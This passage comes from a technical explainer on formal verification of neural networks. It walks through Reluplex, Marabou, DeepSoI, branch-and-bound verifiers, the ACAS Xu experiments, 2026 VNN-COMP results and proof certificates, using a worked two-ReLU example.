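round 2:   f1 ≥ 0.6 + 2·0.1 = 0.8     so x ≥ 0.8 and f2 ≥ 0.3
round 3:   f1 ≥ 0.6 + 2·0.3 = 1.2     but f1 = x ≤ 1
```

The lower bound on f1 now exceeds its upper bound, so the query is UNSAT and the property z ≤ 0.6 holds. The proof needed no split. Substituting f1 = x and f2 = x − 1/2 into the output equation after the first round would have immediately given z = 1 − x ≤ 0.4, which contradicts z ≥ 0.6. Reaching a contradiction from the bounds alone takes more rounds when the threshold is closer to the true maximum of 0.5. For z ≥ 0.51, it takes six.

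Checking every row after every pivot would take a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after each pivot and went through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. They often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the others.

Contradictory bounds can also show which splits to undo. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Splits six to eight played no part in it, so the solver can discard them without trying their other cases. This technique, called conflict analysis, comes from logic solvers.

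### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

The table describes each encounter by seven quantities. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network is used. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The network outputs a score for each of five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million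 simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors on inputs that nobody simulated.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In this table, UNSAT means that the property holds, and the times and splits are totals over all the networks in the row:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 41 | UNSAT | 109.6 h | 1,522,384 |
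| | 4 | timeout | – | – |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst option | 1 | UNSAT | 463 s | 88,388 |
| | 35 | SAT | 22.9 h | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | UNSAT | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never clear of conflict | 42 | UNSAT | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
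| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | UNSAT | 50.1 h | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | SAT | 11.1 h | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | UNSAT | 27.7 h | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

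(The 463 seconds for property 2 may be a misprint. It implies about 190 splits per second, while every other row has fewer than five.)

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 cases, found a violation in 36 and timed out in 5. The completed runs took about ten days of computing time. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns, but the number of splits was tiny by comparison, and the search never went deeper than about 69 nested splits.

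Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation of property 8, however, was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

They also tested local robustness for one network at five arbitrary inputs, with five sizes δ of permitted change. Here are the results for three of the inputs:

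| δ | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 s | UNSAT, 863 s | UNSAT, 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 s | UNSAT, 436 s | UNSAT, 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 s | UNSAT, 99 s | UNSAT, 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 s | UNSAT, 53 s | UNSAT, 221 s |
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 s | UNSAT, 1 s | UNSAT, 6 s |

Input 2 was also robust at every δ. At input 4, as at input 1, the largest safe δ lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and a binary search could narrow that range. For input 5, making δ ten times larger made the proof take more than 2,400 times as long. Proofs of global robustness were feasible only for small networks.

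### The encoding given to Gurobi

Before these experiments, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers. They used eight simple queries on two of the networks, each asking whether some output can reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per query:

| Solver | Type | Solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | simplex with ReLU rules | 8 | 2 to 93 s |
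| Gurobi | MILP | 3 | 1 s |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| CVC4, Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |

This is weaker evidence against MILP than it first appears, because the result depends heavily on how they encoded the ReLUs for Gurobi. They used big-M constraints with one constant M in place of both u and −l, and describe M as large enough to be regarded as infinite. Because it contains no bounds for individual neurons, this is the weakest form of the big-M encoding. Unless Gurobi's preprocessing finds better constants, its first LP excludes almost nothing, and it has to fix many binary variables before it can discard a case. This explanation fits Gurobi's logs, which show that it was fast whenever it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it did.

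Reluplex, by contrast, derived bounds throughout its search. Gurobi could have used such bounds too. In the same year, Ehlers and Tjeng et al. both found that Gurobi ran much faster with constraints based on good bounds.

A tight relaxation does not explain Reluplex's success. Bunel and colleagues point out that its linear part bounds f from above only by f ≤ u, which is looser than the triangle relaxation. In the running example, the looser bound raises the relaxed maximum from 0.75 to 1.

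The choice of queries also limits the comparison. All eight were satisfiable, so they tested how quickly each solver finds a solution, not how quickly it proves that none exists. The repair rules are designed for finding solutions. Reluplex beat Gurobi on a small sample when Gurobi used one poor encoding, but the experiment did not compare Reluplex with a well-encoded MILP.

### Minimising the total ReLU error

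Marabou (2019) is a new implementation of Reluplex by many of the same researchers. It has its own simplex engine, because passing data to and from an external LP solver had slowed Reluplex down. It also added max constraints, linear bound propagation through the layers, and a mode that divides the input range into smaller boxes and solves them in parallel. With four processor cores, Marabou was generally faster than Planet on 180 queries about the aircraft networks, but slower than ReluVal, a verifier built around bound propagation. With 64 cores, it was faster than ReluVal on average and solved every query within two hours.

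This first version still repaired one ReLU at a time. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced these repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI. They trace the risk of cycling to the fact that a repair can violate the linear constraints, which the simplex method then restores by breaking the ReLU again. DeepSoI never leaves the triangle relaxation. It searches within it for a point where the total error of all the ReLUs is 0. The error of one ReLU is

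```
min(f − p, f)
```

Inside the triangle, neither term is negative. The error is 0 only if f = p or f = 0, which means the ReLU condition holds. A point with a total error of 0 therefore represents a real run of the network.

An LP cannot minimise a sum of minimums directly, but choosing one of the two terms for each ReLU turns the sum into an ordinary linear objective. In the running example, the property z ≤ 0.4 is false. Suppose the simplex method returns x = 0, f1 = 0.4 and f2 = 0 for the relaxed query z ≥ 0.4. Here p1 is 0, so the first ReLU has an error of 0.4. Since p1 = 0 counts as active and p2 is negative, DeepSoI starts with the objective (f1 − p1) + f2. The minimum of this objective over the relaxation is 0, reached for example at x = 0.5 and f1 = 0.5. At that point z is 0.5, which is a genuine violation that one further LP can find.

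For the true property z ≤ 0.6, none of the four possible objectives reaches 0:

| Term for first ReLU | Term for second ReLU | Smallest total with z ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 − p1 | f2 | 0.1 |
| f1 − p1 | f2 − p2 | 0.1 |
| f1 | f2 | 0.6 |
| f1 | f2 − p2 | 0.6 |

This proves the property, but with n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ objectives, so the method is rarely practical for proofs on its own. DeepSoI instead explores the objectives at random. It switches the term of one ReLU, solves the new LP and keeps the change if the total falls. If the total rises, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows, which lets it escape local minima. After two rejected changes, it stops, and the solver splits the ReLU whose switches have recently changed the total most.

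Wu and colleagues tested this on 990 robustness queries about 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Each run had one processor thread and an hour. All versions started from the same kind of neuron bounds, computed by linear bound propagation:

| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| splitting with LPs | 463 |
| MILP with Gurobi | 673 |
| splitting with DeepSoI, same rule for choosing splits | 711 |
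| splitting with DeepSoI, new rule for choosing splits | 730 |
| both DeepSoI versions in parallel | 742 |

Replacing the plain LP step with DeepSoI let the solver answer 248 more queries with the same bounds and splitting rule. Compared with ERAN, another leading verifier at the time, the solver with DeepSoI gained most of its advantage on satisfiable queries and did about equally well on unsatisfiable ones.

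The second row is also relevant to the earlier comparison with Gurobi, because it shows that the MILP solved 210 more queries than plain splitting when given proper bounds for each neuron. On some networks it beat the best single version of DeepSoI, solving 77 of the 90 queries on the smallest digit classifier against DeepSoI's 70, but on others it solved far fewer.

### Marabou 2.0

Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that DeepSoI consistently outperformed the Reluplex repairs and replaced them as Marabou's default.

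The new version also changed how splits work. Adding the equation f = p in the middle of a search forces the solver to recompute the tableau. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by introducing an extra variable for each ReLU before the search begins:

```
a = f − p,   a ≥ 0
```

The active case is then the bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive case is f ≤ 0. A split changes one bound, and undoing the split restores it. Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%. The change also saves memory, because the solver no longer has to store a copy of the tableau for every split.

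Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Each query ran on one core with a one-hour limit. Median peak memory use fell from 604 megabytes to 57. These figures measure all the changes together, including better bound propagation, so they don't show how much DeepSoI contributed. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou came second overall and first among tools that did not use graphics processors.

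Marabou 2.0 can also compute bounds for the neurons and then pass the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP. Wu and colleagues added this option because the two approaches tend to succeed on different queries.

Marabou accepts any set of linear and supported non-linear constraints, so a query can cover more than one run of a network. One group checked whether a robot's navigation network could make it go in circles. They chained several copies of the network, added constraints describing how each action changes the robot's situation, and required the last situation to equal the first. Marabou found such loops even where gradient-based searches had found none, and the same kind of loop occurred on real robots.

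### Conv-Reluplex

In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues apply the original Reluplex to image classifiers with convolution and pooling layers. They run an image through these layers, record the resulting features, and encode only the fully connected layers that follow. They then use Reluplex to check whether changing each feature by at most δ can change the label.

If Reluplex finds a violation, the method tries to turn the altered features back into an image. It reverses max-pooling by lowering every value in a block that exceeds the new maximum, and it reverses the convolution by solving an LP for pixel values between 0 and 1 that would produce the required features. If the LP has no solution, the method discards the violation as spurious.

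Xu and colleagues tried this on a network that labels handwritten digits with 94.98% accuracy. For one image of a 6, the label was safe at δ = 0.2, could become a 5 at δ = 0.3, and could also become an 8 at δ = 0.5. They then retrained the network on a mix of ordinary images and 300 reconstructed ones. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 99.65% on other reconstructed images and fell by 0.09 percentage points on ordinary images.

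The retraining result is useful, but the method doesn't verify the whole classifier. The limit δ applies to features, not pixels. A tiny change to the image might move a feature by more than δ, so an UNSAT answer doesn't prove that the image's label is robust. A SAT answer doesn't prove that the label is fragile, because the method doesn't keep the reconstructed image close to the original, and the published example is visibly noisy. In the pooling step, the rule also changes nothing if the new maximum is higher than every value in the block, so the image may not produce the features that Reluplex found.

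An exact encoding can cover the convolution and pooling layers too, so full verification doesn't need this indirect approach. Marabou has supported convolutional networks since 2019. Xu and colleagues don't compare their method with any such verifier, and their most recent reference is from 2018.

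## Splitting into cases, and what solvers settle today

MILP solvers, Reluplex and DeepSoI all split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases when steps that need less computation fail. The general form of this search is branch and bound, which splits only the parts of the problem that a relaxation cannot settle. The strongest verifiers of 2026 use it.

### The algorithm

To prove that z stays below some threshold, the solver keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the whole query. It then repeats these steps:

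1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on z with a relaxation.
2. If the bound is below the threshold, discard the subproblem, because it contains no violation.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the relaxation returns. If the output violates the property, stop with SAT.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU, create one subproblem with it active and one with it inactive, and add both to the list.

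If the list becomes empty, the solver returns UNSAT. This is sound because the two cases of a split together cover every input, and the solver discards a part only when it has a valid bound for it.

The search is complete for the same reason as Reluplex. After at most k splits, a branch has fixed all k unstable ReLUs, and its relaxation is then an exact LP.

The number of cases can grow exponentially in step 4, because every split replaces one subproblem with two, so k unstable ReLUs can lead to 2^k final cases. The cut network for a three-node graph is a small example. Its output is z = |x1 − x2| + |x1 − x3| + |x2 − x3|, which has a true maximum of 2, but the triangle relaxation allows 3. Suppose the property to prove is z ≤ 2.5. The bound is still 3 after a split that gives x1 ≥ x2, and after another that adds x1 ≥ x3. It falls to 2 only once the splits determine the order of all three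 values, so the search ends with six cases, one per ordering. That is far fewer than the 64 activation patterns of the six ReLUs, but larger graphs can require many more cases.

### The tree for the running network

For the property z ≤ 0.6, the relaxation of the whole problem gives an upper bound of 0.75, at x = 0.5. The network outputs only 0.5 there, so this is not a violation and the solver has to split. Splitting the first ReLU finishes the proof:

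```
whole problem                        z ≤ 0.75    undecided
├── first ReLU active     x ≥ 0      z ≤ 0.5     proved
└── first ReLU inactive   x ≤ 0      z ≤ 0       proved
```

The second ReLU never needs a split, because its convex half is enough for this query.

Splitting the second ReLU first works less well. If the solver keeps the original bounds on p1, the first ReLU's triangle stays the same and the false maximum at x = 0.5 survives in both parts. Computing new bounds removes it:

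| Subproblem | Maximum with old bounds | New bounds on p1 | Maximum with new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| second ReLU active, x ≥ 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| second ReLU inactive, x ≤ 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the new bounds make the first ReLU stable. In the second row, they only shrink its triangle, but that is enough.

These bounds come from the inputs alone. If the solver also tightens them with the negated property, z ≥ 0.6, as Ehlers does, it proves the property without splitting. The false property z ≤ 0.4 needs no split either, because the relaxation's first solution, x = 0.5, is a real counterexample.

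### Which ReLU to split

A good choice can make the tree much smaller, but testing every option properly would cost more than it saves. Bunel and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each split with a score. Suppose that linear bound propagation has expressed the output in terms of a layer's post-activations. For a ReLU with bounds l and u, bias b and coefficient c in that expression, the score is:

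```
score = | min(s·c·b, (s − 1)·c·b) + g·max(0, c) |

s = u/(u − l)        g = −u·l/(u − l)
```

The number g is the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU. A split removes this gap, which matters only if c is positive, because otherwise the output bound doesn't use the triangle's upper edge. The other term estimates how the split changes the bound through the neuron's bias, in the worse of the two cases. A single backward pass gives c for every neuron, so scoring all the ReLUs takes little compute.

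In the running network, the first ReLU has c = 1 and b = 0 and scores 0.5. The second has c = −2 and b = −1/2 and scores 0.75. The solver therefore splits the second ReLU first, which is the worse choice. Unless it computes new bounds on p1, it then has to split the first ReLU in both parts and examine seven subproblems instead of three. The score is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for how a split affects other neurons.

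The order in which the solver takes subproblems from the list matters less. With a good order, the solver can find a violation sooner, but if the property is true, it has to settle every subproblem.

### Splitting the input

A solver can also split the range of one input in half. For the running network, splitting the range from −1 to 1 in half has the same effect as splitting the first ReLU, because that ReLU switches at x = 0. In general, a smaller input box tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas the quick updates after a ReLU split mostly help the layers after it.

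Splitting on inputs works well for networks with few of them. Halving the range of each of d inputs once gives 2^d boxes, which is manageable for the aircraft networks but not for images. Choosing carefully which input to split also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. One of Bunel and colleagues' methods estimates the bounds for both halves of each input and picks the input whose worse half has the best estimated bound. For a 28 × 28 image, that requires 1,568 estimates per split.

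Input splitting also has a weaker guarantee of finishing. If several ReLUs switch at the same point, no box around that point, however small, fixes them. The relaxation's error still shrinks with the box, so the search eventually settles any property that holds with some margin. If the maximum equals the threshold exactly, the search may never finish. Bunel and colleagues' optimising version avoids this by stopping when its upper and lower bounds are within a small tolerance of each other.

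### When to recompute bounds

Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but require more work on each. The options range from keeping the bounds from the start of the search to solving two LPs per neuron after every split. Bunel and colleagues also tested a compromise that uses LPs only for the layer just before the split ReLU and faster methods elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues report that, in large networks, verifiers usually keep the hidden-layer bounds from the first pass and improve only the bound on the output. Hidden neurons can outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds takes more computation than the tighter relaxation saves. The clipping method in α,β-CROWN avoids this trade-off by reusing each neuron's stored linear bounds on the smaller set of inputs.

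### Reluplex and MILP as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that earlier complete verifiers were all branch and bound with different choices. Reluplex splits the ReLU that it has repaired too often, and its repairs are a search for violations. Fixing a binary variable in a MILP is the same as splitting a ReLU. Seeing the methods this way made it possible to recombine their parts, and Bunel and colleagues compared several combinations:

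| Method | Splits | Rule for choosing | Bounds on hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | ReLUs | no particular priority | LPs, once at the start |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | first unstable one | LPs after every split |
| BaB | inputs | widest range | LPs after every split |
| BaBSB | inputs | estimated improvement | LPs after every split |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | the score above | fast propagation after every split |

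On 188 queries about the aircraft networks, the best older method, Reluplex, solved 79.26% within two hours per query. BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour, and it reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Part of this gap may come from the software, because Reluplex and Planet used the LP solver GLPK, while the new methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster.

Comparisons among the new methods avoid that problem. BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose which input to split, and BaBSB's rule reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of ten. Splitting inputs rather than ReLUs made little difference on these networks. Planet averaged 0.0015 seconds per subproblem and BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds, but BaBSB was still much faster overall because it needed far fewer subproblems.

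The results were different for image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues used two networks, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, and started with queries that a MILP could solve within 100 seconds. In the same time, Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB solved none of them, and BaBSB solved only some. reluBaB had the tightest bounds, but computing them took too long. BaBSR, with looser bounds and a good splitting rule, was the best method overall, although the MILP was slightly better on the hardest queries about the smaller network.

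No combination was best on every benchmark. On 81 small synthetic networks whose neurons were strongly correlated, the MILP beat every other method, and BaBSR did poorly because it scores each neuron separately. All the properties in that set were true, but Reluplex reported violations for several.

### Why simplex gave way to bound propagation

BaBSR still solves an LP to get each subproblem's final bound. Each LP took 0.17 seconds on the smaller image network and more than two seconds on the larger one, which limited the solver to fewer than 1,800 subproblems an hour on the larger network. Bunel and colleagues identified these LPs as the main bottleneck for large networks.

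The simplex method is hard to speed up with a graphics processor because each pivot depends on the result of the previous one. Linear bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and it can handle many subproblems at once. Its bounds are often looser than an LP's, but the solver can make up for that by examining far more cases.

Plain bound propagation, however, cannot make full use of a split. Suppose the second ReLU in the running network is inactive, so f2 = 0 and x ≤ 1/2. Replacing f1 with its upper line gives z ≤ (x + 1)/2. The method cannot use the condition x ≤ 1/2, so it maximizes this bound over the whole box and gets 1, at x = 1, which is outside the subproblem.

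β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, adds the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since 1/2 − x is never negative in this subproblem, adding β times it keeps the bound valid:

```
z ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β·(1/2 − x)

β = 0      z ≤ (x + 1)/2    at most 1
β = 1/2    z ≤ 0.75         for every x
β = 1      z ≤ 1 − x/2      at most 1.5
```

The best multiplier, 1/2, gives the same 0.75 as the LP. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop adjusting the multipliers at any time and stay sound. These are the same kind of multipliers as in Farkas' lemma, but the solver searches for good values directly instead of obtaining them from a simplex tableau.

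Two further components, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, add cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real run satisfies but some false solutions of the relaxation violate. One example is the inequality that made the running network's relaxation exact earlier, 3·f1 − 2·f2 ≤ x + 1. Adding it with a multiplier of 1/3 removes f1 from the bound:

```
z ≤ f1 − 2·f2 + (x + 1 − 3·f1 + 2·f2)/3
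  = (x + 1)/3 − (4/3)·f2
  ≤ (x + 1)/3 − (4/3)·(x − 1/2)/4
  = 0.5
```

The third line uses the lower bound f2 ≥ (x − 1/2)/4. This proves z ≤ 0.6 with no split and no LP solver.

GCP-CROWN makes bound propagation work with general cutting planes like this one. BICCOS derives them from the search. For example, if the solver has proved that no violation has the first ReLU active and the second inactive, it can add d1 ≤ d2, which rules out that combination in every other subproblem.

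### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the broadest comparison of these tools. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores 0. The best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) gets 100, and the others get a proportional score. Tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits for a benchmark should normally add up to no more than six hours.

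The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. The top six are shown here with their places in 2025, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Solved | Wrong | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
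| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |

(Wrong answers include reported violations without a valid counterexample.)

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. This figure flatters the field somewhat, because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark whose networks have only 128 ReLUs. Without that benchmark, the figure is 91%.

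Vibecheck, in second place, is new. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation and MILP solving, with its own branch and bound, which runs on a graphics processor.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then tries bound propagation, with no branch and bound. It solved 1,551 instances, less than half as many as α,β-CROWN. On the aircraft networks, it solved 92 of 186 instances.

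The results of α,β-CROWN vary widely by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved in 2026 | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft networks) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| sat_relu (logic formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| relusplitter (destabilised networks) | 13,000 to 625,000 | 120 of 120 | 171 of about 220 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
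| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 129 of 200 |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 125 of 200 |

It gave no wrong answers on these benchmarks in 2026, so the remaining instances are unsolved. Some benchmarks used different instances in the two years, so small changes mean little, and the relusplitter sets can't be compared directly.

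The aircraft networks are now easy for solvers. In 2017, Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the 166 cases it finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. Two other tools, ACT and nnenum, gave four wrong answers between them, and Agate, an early prototype, gave another 46. Agate's developer attributes its poor results partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

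The sat_relu benchmark turns 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer, much as the hardness proofs do. Four tools solved every instance. NNV found all 50 violations but proved none of the 50 true properties, while PyRAT proved 39 of them. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, CORA gave 1 and Agate gave 42. The formulas are random and moderate in size, so the four perfect scores don't contradict the worst-case theory.

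Relusplitter rewrites existing networks so that stable ReLUs become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove without changing the function the network computes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94. Agate was the only solver that gave wrong answers, and it gave 18.

### What limits the solvers

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN solved every query about it, but in some of those queries only one pixel can change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, and more than a third of the queries about them remain unsolved.

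This is partly because the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude queries that basic bound propagation could already prove. The solved share therefore measures performance on harder queries, not on a typical image.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any other tool, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points α,β-CROWN missed. The result calls for caution because the benchmark's developers had also removed the queries for which an attack found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. Reported proofs have been wrong before. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, and Kaulen and colleagues found 19 of those proofs wrong when they checked other tools' counterexamples slightly more leniently.

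A larger experiment gives a better picture of everyday performance. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. Training had specifically made these networks easier to verify. Even so, 2,994 queries, or 5%, timed out. The results for two of the networks, which classify small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, were:

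| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has the lower proved robustness, but the solver timed out on too many queries for us to tell which network is more robust. If every query that timed out were true, the wider network's robustness would be 74.61% and the other network's would be 72.62%.

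### The distance to large language models

Of the networks in the table, the competition's vision transformers are the most similar to language models. They have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers deliberately kept them small and replaced one standard type of layer with another that is easier to verify. A fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large.

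Attention is an obstacle in addition to size, because it does not divide into finitely many linear cases. A solver can split the range of an attention operation and bound each part, but unlike with ReLUs, the search does not end in an exact LP. The property to verify is also hard to state, because "small changes to every pixel" has no obvious equivalent for text.

The safeNLP benchmark leaves the language model out of the verification. An existing model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents with 30 values. A network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each query takes the smallest box containing the lists for generated rewordings of a sentence, and the solver must determine whether every point in the box gets the same label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 1,080 queries.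 The proofs cover the small classifier but not the model that produces the lists, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

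## Checking the solver's answer

A SAT answer comes with an input that anyone can check by running it through the network. An UNSAT answer has no such input, so checking it requires a record of how the solver ruled out every case. Even a flawless record usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its calculations.

### Replaying a violating input

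A replay has to confirm both that the input lies in the permitted range and that the output violates the property. If a solver reports that the running example network violates z ≤ 0.4 at x = 0.45, a single evaluation gives z = 0.45 and confirms the violation. If the replay fails, the query is still unanswered, because another input may violate the property.

The solver and the software that replays the input both round, so they can disagree about an output very close to the threshold. Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting inputs and outputs that broke the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance, but a tolerance on inputs changes the problem. For example, a query might limit x to at most 0.25 and ask whether the running network can reach z = 0.25005. The answer is UNSAT, because z never exceeds 0.25 on that range. But x = 0.25005 breaks the input bound by only 0.00005 and produces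 z = 0.25005. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on inputs, one solver could prove the property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule that the competition adopted in 2026:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exactly within the specification | exactly violates the property | full points, and refutes other tools' UNSAT answers |
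| exactly within the specification | misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | full points, but refutes nobody |
| outside the specification, by any amount | – | not accepted |

In the example, x = 0.25005 now fails, while x = 0.25 falls in the second row. The organisers kept some tolerance on outputs because a genuine violation can appear slightly on the wrong side of the threshold when other software adds the same numbers in a different order.

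The reference run uses a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks, and the organisers ignore any outputs that the tools report. This makes the results reproducible, but they still depend on the software because the reference run rounds too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. Outside a competition, the natural reference is the deployed software running on its own hardware.

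The competition checks UNSAT answers much less directly. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the UNSAT answer stands. A wrong UNSAT answer can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation.

### A certificate for the running network

A certificate for an UNSAT answer is a tree of splits with a Farkas proof at each leaf. For the query z ≥ 0.6 on the running network, one split on the first ReLU is enough. Each leaf lists constraints and their multipliers, and the last line is their sum:

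```
first ReLU active (f1 = x)
   z                ≥  0.6     times 1     negated property
  −z + f1 − 2·f2    =  0       times 1     output layer
   x − f1           =  0       times 1     from the split
   f2               ≥  0       times 1     second ReLU
   f2 − x           ≥ −0.5     times 1     second ReLU
   0                ≥  0.1     impossible

first ReLU inactive (f1 = 0)
   z                ≥  0.6     times 1     negated property
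  −z + f1 − 2·f2    =  0       times 1     output layer
  −f1               ≥  0       times 1     from the split
   f2               ≥  0       times 2     second ReLU
   0                ≥  0.6     impossible
```

The leaves contain two bounds derived earlier, now written as sums that a program can check: z ≤ 0.5 in the active case and z = −2·f2 ≤ 0 in the inactive case.

A checker must confirm that every constraint comes from the query, a split on the path to the leaf, or a valid fact about a ReLU, such as f2 ≥ 0. It must also confirm that the children of each split are the active and inactive cases of the same ReLU, and that each sum is a contradiction with no negative multiplier on an inequality. These checks don't involve searching, so a checker can be far simpler than a solver.

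### Certificates from a simplex-based verifier

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce certificates.

Their leaves use a variant of Farkas' lemma that suits the simplex method. A leaf stores one multiplier per equation, and the inequalities enter only as bounds on single variables. With the extra variable a2 = f2 − p2, the equations in the active leaf combine into

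```
z + f2 + a2 = 0.5
```

The three variables have lower bounds of 0.6, 0 and 0, so the left side is at least 0.6, which is a contradiction. As in the earlier simplex example, the tableau row that reveals the contradiction is already such a combination, so the solver only has to keep track of the weights.

Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times during the search, and most of these steps play no part in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore store one vector of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, rather than a proof for every step. When a bound improves, the solver updates its vector so that the new bound still follows directly from the constraints at that node.

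Some deductions can't take this form because they depend on the ReLU itself. In the running example, z ≥ 0.6 and f2 ≥ 0 give f1 ≥ 0.6 by a linear step, but concluding from this that the first ReLU must be active requires the ReLU's definition. A certificate records such a step as a lemma, which names the rule and includes a Farkas proof of the bound the rule uses. The checker accepts only rules from an agreed list. If the list includes this rule, the running example needs one lemma and one leaf, with no split.

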